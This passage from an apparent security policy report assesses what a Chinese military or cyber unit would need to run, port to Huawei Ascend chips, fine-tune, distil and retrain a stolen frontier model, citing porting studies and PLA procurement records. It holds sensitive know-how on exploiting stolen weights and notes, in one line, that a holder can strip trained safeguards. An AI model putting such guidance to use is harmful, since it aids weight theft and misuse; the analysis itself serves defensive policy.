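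To use a model as an agent, an operator also needs a program, often called a harness, that gives the model a list of its tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The serving software helps by forcing the model's output into a format that other programs can read. Many open-source harnesses exist, so the harness is probably the easiest part to replace. But developers train their models on particular tools and formats, so a stolen model may work less well in a harness it wasn't trained with.

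### Why published models run at once

Serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang combine most of these parts. Each has a shared scheduler, cache manager and kernel library, plus a separate definition for each model family it supports. Both are open source, and their teams have founded companies, Inferact and RadixArk, that have raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

On Nvidia hardware, both engines ran V4 Pro as soon as DeepSeek released it, and Shan and colleagues found that most of the advertised set-ups for newer chips worked without major trouble. To prepare for this, a developer that wants people to use its model publishes the design, and the engine teams and chip makers write the new definition and tune the kernels, often together. Shan and colleagues estimate that tuning V4 took thousands of engineering hours in its first six weeks. Nobody does this work for a model whose design is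 secret, so a thief who loaded a closed model's files into vLLM would find no matching definition unless the model happened to be a close copy of a published one.

DeepSeek's engine shows how closely a company's serving software can be tied to its hardware and internal systems. It began as a version of vLLM, according to kv.by's *DeepSeek открыл код движка DeepInfer*, and DeepSeek published it in October 2026 as DeepInfer. DeepSeek says one cluster running it handles 155 trillion tokens a day, about 200 times what the company's whole service processed on the day in 2025 described above. The published version runs only one model, V4.1 Flash. ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* reports that it works only on Huawei's Ascend 950 and on Blackwell, Nvidia's latest generation in wide use, and that DeepSeek plans no support for the older Hopper chips, the H100 and H200. DeepSeek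 did not release the code that manages caches and balances load because it is too closely tied to internal systems. The smallest efficient set-up has 128 accelerators, half for reading prompts and half for writing answers.

A thief who took an American developer's serving code along with the weights would probably face the same difficulty on a larger scale. The code that shows how the model works would be very useful, but much of the rest would refer to storage, networks and clusters that the thief doesn't have.

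### Moving a model to other chips

The code that makes a model run fast is specific to the hardware, even though the weights are the same numbers on any chip. Google runs its Gemini models on its own accelerators, called TPUs. Anthropic uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's chips. Google's engineers write most of their models in JAX, a framework that compiles to TPU instructions. JAX code also runs on Nvidia chips, but the hand-tuned parts and the plan for dividing the model among chips don't carry over. Trainium has its own compiler and libraries, and SemiAnalysis listed native PyTorch support for it as news only in October 2026. China's military and intelligence services can't buy TPUs or Trainium chips, so they would have to adapt the software for a model built for either to run on other chips.

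Moving between two generations of Nvidia chips also takes work. In a GB300 rack, an engine can spread a model's experts over many of the 72 accelerators without using the slower network between servers. Shan and colleagues note that on older machines with eight accelerators each, the engine has to use that network much sooner, and the operator has to divide the model differently. The vLLM team treated support for V4 on Hopper chips as a separate task.

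The largest move is from Nvidia's software to Huawei's. Nvidia has developed its CUDA platform since 2007, and CANN is Huawei's equivalent. *Stack battles* (2026), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes both as the layer that turns AI algorithms into efficient machine code, designed closely together with the chips it runs on. The table below matches the main parts of the two platforms, using Yu's *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) for communication and *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training a model with Huawei's Ascend chips, for the rest.

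| Layer | What it does | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and runtime | Connects programs to the chip and starts work on it | Nvidia driver and runtime | Ascend driver and runtime |
| Kernel language | Lets engineers write their own kernels | CUDA C | Ascend C |
| Operator library | Supplies ready-made kernels | cuDNN | aclNN |
| Communication library | Moves data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |

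The two lists look alike, but the programming is different. In CUDA, an engineer mostly describes what thousands of parallel threads should do. *AgenticCANN* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an Ascend C programmer must cut the data into pieces that fit a small buffer on the chip, schedule each transfer, and insert the points where one stage waits for another. A small error in any of these can stop the program from compiling or crash it. Far fewer people know how to do this, and there is far less public code to copy. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* reports a Huawei researcher's complaint that CANN makes the company's chips difficult and unstable to use.

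Opinions differ on how much this matters in practice. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on Huawei's 384-chip system, calls porting existing work to Ascend "almost friction-free". *MindVL*, from the same year, reports that simple adaptation of CUDA-based training software is costly and loses performance. Records of actual ports suggest that how much it matters depends mainly on the model's size and novelty.

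### Ports to Ascend

Small, conventional models are easy to move to other chips. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), a paper on shortening models' reasoning, repeated its experiment on one node of eight Ascend 910B chips, using a Huawei model with 7 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the models in the last section. The main adaptations were switching off a compiler that Ascend lacked, running the model without splitting it across chips, and adjusting one function so that vLLM's cache would work. Huawei had designed both the model and the chip, so this is close to the easiest possible case.

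Yu describes a much harder deployment. He put two versions of DeepSeek's V4 Flash on a single machine with sixteen Ascend 910 chips, using the vendor's plugin that adapts vLLM to Ascend. He used one version to grade other models' answers and ran the other, with an image-reading component attached, on medical and general visual tests. Neither would start until he had patched the plugin, and he applied twelve patches in all. He turned off several features that speed up output because they gave wrong results or made the service unstable. One bug silently corrupted the model's internal numbers whenever he split the layers between two groups of chips. Under sustained load, the chips reported memory faults that crashed the program, so he added a monitor that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when it failed.

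The grading service reached its highest total output at about four parallel streams of requests. With six, the queue filled and each stream ran roughly five times slower. Both services eventually worked correctly, and the image model's test scores matched or exceeded those of a reference version. Yu concludes that engineering effort, not the price of the hardware, is the main cost of using such a platform. His study covers one machine and one version of the plugin, and he expects later releases to fix several of the faults. He also had the published model and its reference code throughout.

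DeepSeek's own port of V4 is the best-known case, but the accounts of how long it took are weak. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a report by The Information that V4 came out several months late because DeepSeek was rewriting code with Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip maker. An account linked to China's state broadcaster also blamed the delay on the move to Ascend, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account*. CGTN (2026), the broadcaster's international channel, gave the longest estimate, a 15-month migration in which the team rewrote more than 200 core operators, the basic steps that kernels carry out. Huawei sent engineers to work on site. CGTN names no source for these figures, and state media have a reason to present China's self-reliance as heroic. The 15 months also cover more than serving, since CGTN's account includes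 training runs that crashed.

Within hours of V4's release in April 2026, Huawei announced that its whole line of large Ascend systems was "fully adapted" to the model, the South China Morning Post reported. Shan and colleagues found that CANN and CUDA were the only software stacks that handled V4 properly on the first day. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1 more than a year earlier, only CUDA had managed it. TrendForce adds that several other Chinese chip makers also supported V4 on release day, whereas support on chips other than Nvidia's had typically lagged by months. These companies could do that because DeepSeek wanted them to. A thief would start without such preparation, and a port that took several months would use up most of a six-month lead.

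Since then DeepSeek and Huawei have made parts of the work reusable. On 30 September 2026 they released Ascend versions of DeepSeek's libraries for multiplying matrices and for passing tokens between experts. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* explains that these keep the programming interfaces of the Nvidia versions, so engineers can move code with fewer changes. The libraries require the Ascend 950, so they don't run on the 910 series that Yu used. In December DeepSeek published the DeepInfer code that it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to its own customers on Ascend chips. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* notes that an operator must still add a cache system and load balancing to run a full online service.

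DeepSeek's figures for that service are the best public evidence of speed on Ascend. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each stream then ran at about 138 tokens a second (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Most of the input came from the cache, which reduced the computation needed.

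DeepSeek's revenue figures allow a rough comparison with Nvidia. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that each Ascend card earned DeepSeek the equivalent of $17.60 an hour at off-peak prices. In October, when DeepSeek had tested DeepInfer's speed only on Nvidia chips, it gave a figure of $38 per accelerator-hour, also at off-peak prices. If prices and workloads were similar, an Ascend 950 did a little under half the work of a Blackwell chip. Both figures come from DeepSeek, and nobody has checked them. By these figures, the newest Ascend chips are much closer to current Nvidia hardware than the H200s in the agent test above, and a unit that owned Ascend 950s might need far fewer machines than the H200 counts suggest.

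Huawei sends teams of engineers to large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move CUDA training code to its Ascend chips and keep it running, according to a finding by the research institute Epoch AI, cited by TechRadar. Shan and Patel (2026) argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that neither company could have succeeded alone, because Huawei had no leading AI laboratory to test its chips and DeepSeek could not buy the computing power it needed. If Tencent needs Huawei's help, a cyber unit with Ascend chips and an unfamiliar model would probably need it too. The unit would then have to tell outsiders at least how the model is built.

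### Is software the real bottleneck?

These cases could support the view that software limits a thief more than chips do. A state can buy or seize 24 accelerators, but it can't buy the design of a closed model. Two replies to this view have some force.

Small teams have repeatedly rebuilt inference code for models whose designs were public, sometimes within days. In March 2023, weights that Meta had given only to approved researchers leaked onto the internet. About a week later the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which ran the model on a laptop. The team behind SGLang later came close to DeepSeek's output per node on rented chips. But Meta had already published a paper and working code for its model, and DeepSeek had published papers and several of its libraries. These cases therefore don't show whether a few good engineers could do the same for an unknown design.

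A newer reply is that AI coding agents can now do much of this work. The evidence is strongest for Nvidia chips. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose coding agents a PyTorch version of several operations, a way to measure speed, and short instructions on optimising CUDA code. No human wrote any CUDA. For the step that runs a model's experts, the agents' kernel was 1.71 times as fast as the one in FlashInfer, a library that serving engines use. In the official evaluation, part of a 2026 contest, the best agent-assisted entry reached 1.68 times. For known operations on Nvidia chips, agents can already match or beat published expert work.

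Agents initially did much worse on Ascend. *CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which models that had one attempt at a kernel succeeded 44 to 53 percent of the time in CUDA and at most 2.1 percent in Ascend C. The likely reason is that the models had seen little Ascend code in training. In July 2026, Qiu and colleagues found that without added expert knowledge, their models couldn't produce a single program that compiled for anything beyond the simplest operations. When the models were given a structured guide to the chip, with rules for dividing data and verified examples, their success rate on the Ascend 910B rose to between 90 and 100 percent for simple operations and for normalisation, which rescales numbers between steps. It was 56 percent for an operation that fused two steps into one, and zero for one that added a short list of numbers across a larger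 table.

By October, Pan and colleagues at Huawei had built a more advanced system, in which agents write an Ascend kernel, install it, test it on the chip and repair it. On 53 operators for the Ascend 950, the kernels passed all of the standard test cases and 98 percent of the hidden ones, and ran on average a third faster than the baseline. In one example, the agents cut a kernel's running time by 47 percent over 20 rounds of changes. Huawei tested its own product on its own benchmark, with a different chip and different operations from the July study, so comparing the two sets of scores doesn't measure progress exactly, though the direction is clear. The system works well partly because agents share a store of lessons, which people review before other agents rely on them. Huawei has released the system as open source, and a unit that used it could use the knowledge of Huawei's experts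 without having to call them in.

*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agent-written kernels, notes that each new model family brings new forms of attention and expert routing that someone must rework for Ascend, so the need for such tools recurs. A stolen American model would bring several of these new forms at once.

All of these experiments gave the agents a correct version of the operation to test the new one against, which a thief may lack. Agents can make known arithmetic run fast, and the 2026 results suggest that a shortage of kernel experts will matter less each year. None of the experiments tested whether agents could recover the design of a secret model. If the thieves took the developer's model code as well as the weights, most of the remaining work is work agents already do well on Nvidia chips and increasingly well on Ascend. If they took only the weights, the main obstacle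 is recovering the model's design, and more chips won't help with that.

How much the software matters also depends on the level of use. Specialists running a trial can put a few hundred questions to a model that writes two tokens a second. A unit whose agents work all day needs good kernels and a good scheduler. For a whole army, doubling the speed halves the number of data centres needed.

Using American agents for this work would be risky because the thief would have to send code from a stolen model to an American company's servers, perhaps the victim's. Chinese models avoid that risk. Qiu and colleagues got their results with DeepSeek's V4 models, which a unit could run on a closed network.

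## What it takes to adapt a model once it is running

A stolen model behaves the way its developer trained it to. It is set up for the developer's tools and formats, and its knowledge ends at the date when the developer collected the training text. Whoever holds the copy can change this by training it further. The least demanding method takes a night on the machines that already serve the model, and the most demanding takes thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. The holder can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

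### Training a small add-on

In training, software shows the model an example, compares the token it predicted with the right one, and shifts the weights slightly to make the right one more probable. The cheapest way to do this with a large model is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on beside them. For a table of weights W, the add-on consists of two thin tables, A and B, whose product corrects the original:

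new table = W + B × A

A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many. Tables this thin can represent only fairly simple corrections, but these are often enough to teach a model a report format or the vocabulary of a field.

An engineer supplies examples of requests with good answers, from a few hundred to perhaps a hundred thousand. Training on these examples produces a small add-on file that the serving software loads alongside the model. Machines that can hold the model can usually train the add-on too, if they have some spare memory for intermediate results. For a published model, one or two engineers who know the tools can do the work.

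The nearest military example is older. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, 2024) reports that six researchers, some of them from two institutes of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue to build an assistant called ChatBIT. The article doesn't make clear whether they trained an add-on or the whole model, but either way the job was small. If each record averaged 500 tokens, the data would come to 50 million tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, a single H100 would process them in about three hours. Two nodes of H200s holding Mistral Large 4 would need less than an hour for the same data, or one night at a tenth of the usual efficiency.

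A model can't learn much from so little data. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called it "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do.

### Training all the weights

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so it needs far more memory than serving. For each weight, the software stores the weight itself, its latest correction, and two running averages of past corrections that keep training steady. The weight and the correction take two bytes each and the averages take four each, for a total of 12 bytes per weight, compared with one byte for a model served at 8 bits. Large 4 would need 12.6 TB, or at least twelve H200 nodes on a fast network, not counting intermediate results. A body that owns two nodes can run such a model and train an add-on for it, but it can't retrain the whole model at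 any useful speed.

The training material can be examples of good answers, as with an add-on, or a large body of ordinary text in a new field or language, which engineers call continued pretraining. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of both. The researchers, at the Indian company Gnani.AI, wanted to improve an open Nvidia model's performance in Indian languages. The model has about 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. They added 32,000 entries to its vocabulary, trained it on more than a trillion tokens of text, and then fine-tuned it on examples.

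Continued pretraining took about 35,000 H200-hours and fine-tuning another 17,000. The report's throughput figures imply that fine-tuning ran on 256 H200s, and at that size both stages would take about nine days. The report names a core team of six and a technical lead. The model gained 5.2 points on a set of Indian-language tests and lost 1.7 on English ones. Continued pretraining on the same text would take about fifteen times as much computing for a model with as many active parameters as Large 4, or three weeks on 1,000 H200s.

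These totals leave out tests, discarded runs and side experiments, and some of the discarded runs show why experience matters. In one, the team meant to freeze the old vocabulary while training the new entries, but a routine in the training software that shrinks every weight a little at each step kept shrinking the frozen ones. After 8,000 steps the frozen weights had drifted by about 4 percent, and the model's score on a test of everyday reasoning had fallen from 79 percent to 34 percent.

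Universities and small laboratories can do this kind of work on small models. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) describes continued pretraining of an open 7-billion-parameter model on 64 H100s, and fine-tuning on 16.

### Reinforcement learning on new tasks

Fine-tuning needs examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to score the results. The model attempts each task several times, and the software makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. In a common version, the push that each attempt gives to the weights is proportional to

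(score of the attempt − average score of the group) × gradient of the attempt's log-probability

For each attempt at a task, the gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to make that attempt more likely. It is multiplied by the attempt's score minus the average score. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25, so the gradient is multiplied by 0.75 for each success and by -0.25 for each failure. In this way the model can learn to do things that nobody has written out for it, and it can become better at the tasks than the people who set them.

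*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one group of accelerators runs the model to produce attempts at tasks, a second group adjusts the weights, and a coordinating program sends scored attempts to the second group and new weights to the first. Each kind of task also needs an environment, a simulated workplace with tools and an automatic check of the result. A hacking unit would have to build practice networks to serve as these environments.

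Adapting a small model takes little computing power. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) reports runs of 14 to 50 hours on 16 or 32 H100s for open models with between 4 and 30 billion parameters. Senghaas and colleagues at the American company Prime Intellect trained a larger model, a Zhipu base model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. According to Prime Intellect, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and several comparison runs occupied 512 H200s over two months. The report has 22 authors, and their model did about 8 percent better on a coding test than Zhipu's own trained version.

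Exploratory experiments can use much more computing power than the final run. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes reinforcement learning runs on small models that each took up to five days on one node of eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip, or at most 960 accelerator-hours. All the paper's experiments together used more than a million accelerator-hours.

Reinforcement learning can also damage behavior it doesn't reward. Raj and colleagues rewarded correct answers but not the choice of language. In a test that asked the model to extract answers from Indian-language texts, the share of answers it gave in English rose from 9 percent to 92 percent. The model could apparently still read the texts, and a separate experiment that rewarded using the right language corrected the problem. A Chinese unit training an American model on its own tasks should expect similar side effects.

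The largest well-documented case is Composer 2, the model that Anysphere built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for its Cursor coding tool. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and is about the size of Large 4. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on code followed by reinforcement learning on software tasks. On Anysphere's own benchmark, drawn from its engineers' working sessions, K2.5 scored 36.0, Composer 2 scored 61.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. Moonshot published K2.5 early in 2026 and Composer 2 came out in March, so the work took at most about three months unless Anysphere had the weights before they were published.

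The report names 54 contributors but doesn't give the number of accelerators, which other statements suggest was large. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, who works on Cursor, said only about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model. For the next version, built on the same base, Cursor says that 85 percent of the computing went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If both figures count the two companies' computing in the same way, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot had, and later nearly six times. The ten-day estimate in the section on accelerators assumed further training on a tenth of the original tokens, a modest update by comparison.

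Anysphere's engineers wrote their own kernels, exclusively for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They found that a fast, approximate kind of division in one number format made the training fail after about a hundred steps. The training job spread over three regions, and the simulated workplaces ran on clusters that could each manage hundreds of thousands of virtual computers. Even so, Anysphere relied on Fireworks, the firm that suffered the October breaches, to run the attempts. Moonshot says in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) that Anysphere used K2.5 through Fireworks' platform. A thief who wanted to keep custody of the weights would have to run both the training and the attempts itself.

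### Training a successor

After building two models on the same open base, Anysphere began training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI. The company says the new model will use ten times as much total computing, in a data centre with the equivalent of a million H100s. A base model fixes the size and most of the design of everything built on it, so a developer with enough machines will eventually want to start over.

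Developers can also train a new model on far smaller clusters. The American start-up Arcee trained its open model Trinity Large on 2,048 Blackwell Ultra accelerators, according to NVIDIA, fewer than Mistral used for either of its last two large models. These accounts don't include team sizes. Training a new model requires collecting trillions of tokens of text and running a large cluster, in addition to the work described above, so several dozen experienced people is a reasonable guess.

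A stolen model could help train a successor even if its weights never became part of the new model. It could write training examples and grade the new model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Just Security reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader in this way, through fraudulent accounts and without having the weights.

### Distillation

Distillation leaves the stolen model as it is and uses its output to train a smaller one. The large model is the teacher and the small one the student. In the simplest form the student learns from the text that the teacher writes. In a richer form it learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, and training reduces this quantity at each position:

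loss = − Σ p_teacher(token) × log p_student(token)

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so the student also learns which wrong answers the teacher gives a relatively high probability. A customer of a closed model normally sees only the chosen words, and often only a summary of the reasoning behind them. A thief with the weights can see all the probabilities and all the reasoning, and no company can cut off its access.

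In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect output from over 16 million exchanges with Claude, Just Security reports. When Anthropic closed accounts, others replaced them within hours. A thief with the weights could generate such output without any accounts. If an exchange produced 2,000 tokens on average, those 16 million contained 32 billion tokens. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for V4 Pro on B200s, ten nodes could generate that much in less than three weeks. Training an 8-billion-parameter student model on that text for one pass would take one H200 node about a week. The finished student would run on a single accelerator, so a unit could distribute it without distributing the stolen weights.

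A distilled model is weaker than the model whose outputs it was trained on, and usually narrower. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, said distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain the progress of Chinese laboratories. Just Security also concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much any one distillation campaign gained.

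The best evidence of military interest is a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, which AsiaOne published on 1 August as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, had collected more than 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked them and found about two dozen more cases. Researchers linked to the PLA and the arms industry had used the output of American models to train their own small models, mainly because small models could run on local machines.

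In one paper, members of PLA Unit 96941 describe using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write summaries of software code, then training a Chinese model on those summaries so that it could do the same job inside military networks. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. Reuters calls the unit a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, but Cheung (2026), in the Jamestown study *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, infers from its number that it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles. According to Cheung, the paper reports no significant difference in quality between the two models' summaries. At the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a program that classifies social media posts.

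Some of the cases do not concern American models. The National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and the Academy of Military Science did something similar with target recognition. Neither report mentions an American teacher model. The count of 80 is therefore a better measure of how common distillation is in military research than of how much the PLA has taken from OpenAI or Anthropic.

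Cheung also acknowledges that he used only openly available papers, which appear one to two years after the work and so describe experiments with models from 2023 and 2024. He treats them as showing the minimum of Chinese abilities, and he calls the role of distilled Western models in China's AI problematic but not decisive. Three of his footnotes seem to be swapped. The one for the Claude classifier, for example, cites a paper on attacks against models in military command systems. This is probably a clerical error, but readers relying on a single case may want to check the original. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, a longer copy of the Reuters story, quotes Trevor Koverko, the founder of an AI data company, who describes distillation as moving selected abilities into a cheaper system under local control.

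The papers show that some military researchers can train small models for narrow jobs. They contain no evidence that any unit has retrained a trillion-parameter model. The section on staff covers how many engineers the armed forces have for such work.

### Who can use a model and who can build on it

The public cases needed vastly different amounts of computing. The table converts these amounts to accelerator-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran.

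| Case | Size of the model | Work | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Reward Engineering* | 4 to 30 billion | One reinforcement-learning run | 350 to 800 |
| Raj and colleagues | 30 billion | Continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 53,000, without failed runs |
| Senghaas and colleagues | 106 billion | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with comparison runs | At most 740,000 |
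| *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* | 4 to 12 billion | All experiments for one paper | More than 1 million |

A stolen frontier model would be much larger than any of these. If computing time grows with the number of active parameters, repeating Prime Intellect's work on a model like Large 4 would take about 3 million H200-hours, or 1,000 H200s running for four months. A few nodes would be too slow for work on that scale, though better-prepared engineers would waste less computing time, and a body that wanted only one new skill could stop much earlier.

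Training a model also takes harder software than serving it. Serving requires only the arithmetic that turns input into output, while training also requires running that arithmetic backwards to find out how each weight contributed to the error. In a mixture-of-experts model, small rounding differences between the serving and training machines can send the same token to different experts, which corrupts the weight updates. Anysphere's engineers dealt with this by recording which experts the serving machines had used and making the training machines use the same ones. A thief would have to solve such problems for a model whose design it may have had to reconstruct.

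The stolen files may also be a poor starting point for further training. Raj et al. and Senghaas et al. both began with base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. A thief who copied weights from the machines that serve customers would get only the finished assistant, and a lot of further training could undo some of the behaviour that made it worth stealing.

Seven people are listed as authors for the 30-billion-parameter model, 22 for the 106-billion one and 54 for Composer 2. These counts are a rough measure of team size, since they leave out support staff and may include people who helped for a week. Still, a group that can serve a stolen model and train add-ons for it could be quite small, while improving the model in general probably takes dozens of people and a cluster with computing time to waste.

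### How quickly an unimproved copy loses its value

A stolen copy doesn't get worse, but the models that anyone can download get better. Just Security puts the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones at about seven months since 2023, a month longer than Lohn and 80,000 Hours estimate. The lag limits how long a stolen model stays ahead of the open ones:

useful months = lag − age of the model when stolen − months needed to get it running

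If a service steals a model two months after release and needs two more to get it running, it has three months of advantage left. A model stolen before release stays useful for longer, so unreleased models are the better target. An open model from Zhipu took five months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits, which is consistent with an advantage that lasts only months.

The lag is an average, and it is longer for some work. On Anysphere's own benchmark in March 2026, the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 42.7 and 36.0, while Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which by then had a successor, scored 48.4. An unimproved copy of Opus 4.5 would still have beaten the open models of the day on long programming tasks. Its lead over K2.5 was smaller on a public test of software repairs, where it scored 73.8 and K2.5 scored 65.1.

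After the stolen copy loses its advantage, it can still find the same router flaws as before, but defenders can by then search for them with newer models. Its training data also doesn't cover later versions of the programs it is supposed to attack. An add-on or a search tool can supply some of that missing information, but neither improves the model's general ability much.

Further training could extend the copy's useful life, as Composer 2 shows for the open model K2.5. A stolen model might not gain as much, because its developer has probably already done much of the reinforcement learning that K2.5 lacked. A body that can do what Anysphere did also has less reason to steal, because Composer 2, built on weights that anyone could download, scored well above Opus 4.5 on Anysphere's benchmark and level with it on the public one.

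## Accelerators in military and intelligence units: what the records show

Nearly everything outsiders know about the PLA's accelerators comes from the notices it publishes for suppliers, through which it buys much of its equipment. A buyer may begin with a request for comments on a planned order. A tender, or request for proposals, invites bids, and an award notice names the winner and usually the price. None of these documents proves that a machine arrived, but together they give a fair idea of what the units want, how much they can spend and which models they hope to run.

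### Six years of orders

The largest study of the notices is John Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), from WireScreen, an American firm that sells data on Chinese companies. It analyses more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name an accelerator by model, according to WireScreen's summary, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which gives counts for four Nvidia chips.

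| Chip | Records | When Washington barred sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Autumn 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Autumn 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | October 2023 |

Like the H800, the A800 is a version made for China, with slower links between chips. It was on legal sale for only about a year and appeared in 70 records in that time, while the A100 has averaged about 30 records a year since it came out in 2020. Military buyers seem to have switched quickly to the model that Nvidia could still sell in China. They also kept asking for the A100, H100 and H800 after the US banned the sale of all three to China.

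The four chips are all older than the H200, and none has more than 80 GB of memory. The H200 did badly in the agent test described in the section on accelerators, so a unit that relied on these chips would need at least as many machines as the H200 figures there imply, and probably more.

The buyers came from nearly every part of the armed forces, including the Rocket Force, the Air Force, the Aerospace Force and the equipment department of the Central Military Commission. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that some of the buyers simulate nuclear explosions or plan war games. The largest buyer among the services was the Cyberspace Force, which would have the most obvious use for a stolen model that is good at hacking.

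The cyber units' orders were small, judging by the public details. In January 2024 a unit in Beijing asked for four servers with A100 chips that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Another unit ordered A100s and A800s in 2023, along with security equipment from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper. WireScreen thinks this unit was building a range for practising attacks, since foreign networks use the same equipment.

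The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes two older cases. In late 2022 a signals-intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a construction contract worth 2.56 million yuan ($354,000) that also required the contractor to supply four Nvidia workstations. The same year, a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong chose Sitonholy, then one of Nvidia's top-ranked partners in China, to supply accelerators for 780,000 yuan. The US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring American products for the PLA, but the records don't show whether it filled this order.

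### The Jiangnan Institute's failed tenders

The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology in Wuxi is one of the Cyberspace Force's main research institutes. The United States put it on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in 2019 for developing supercomputers for the military. Its cyber mission, military secrecy and staff used to large computers make it better suited to running stolen weights than most of the units in the records.

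The institute also had the most visible trouble with export controls of any buyer here. After the United States tightened them in 2022 and 2023, the Times reports, some of the institute's tenders for American AI hardware ended without a purchase, and it had to relist them in another form. Chinese procurement rules generally void a tender that draws fewer than three qualified bidders, so a failed tender doesn't prove that no supplier had the chips. A few may have had them but been unwilling to bid openly.

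Costello told the Times that the military took about a year to adapt. It lowered some technical requirements and began buying through a wider range of firms. WireScreen traced 374 suppliers, from publicly traded distributors to companies with a single employee that did nothing but bid for one blacklisted buyer. Some had switched in a day from trading food to selling accelerators.

A year is longer than a stolen model would stay ahead of the open ones. A unit that faced such delays after a theft would have to use chips it already owned or persuade the leadership to reassign some from elsewhere.

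### Which orders would hold a trillion-parameter model

McFaul and Bresnick describe two more recent cases in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s. It wanted to use two language models, a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion, to study how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. Two months later, a PLA buyer asked for a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick think this could include modelling weapons.

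The table compares these orders with the requirements of Mistral Large 4, the 1.05-trillion-parameter model used as the example in the section on accelerators. It assumes eight chips per server because the published accounts don't give the number for the A100 and H20 machines. The last column gives the number of 100,000-token conversations whose caches would fit in the memory left after loading the model's weights.

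| Order | Total memory | Largest copy of the model that fits | Long conversations at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four workstations, Nanjing, 2022 | Unknown, in separate machines | Probably none | None |
| Accelerators for 780,000 yuan, Guangdong, 2022 | Probably about 0.3 TB | None | None |
| Four A100 servers, Beijing, 2024 | 1.3 or 2.6 TB | 8 bits or 16 bits | 33 to 218, at 8 bits |
| Sixteen H100s, research laboratory, 2025 | 1.3 TB | 8 bits | 33 |
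| One H20 server, 2025 | 0.8 TB | 4 bits | 35 |

The Beijing order has such a wide range because the A100 comes with either 40 or 80 GB of memory. With the 80 GB version, the unit could load even the 16-bit weights and have room left for 66 long conversations.

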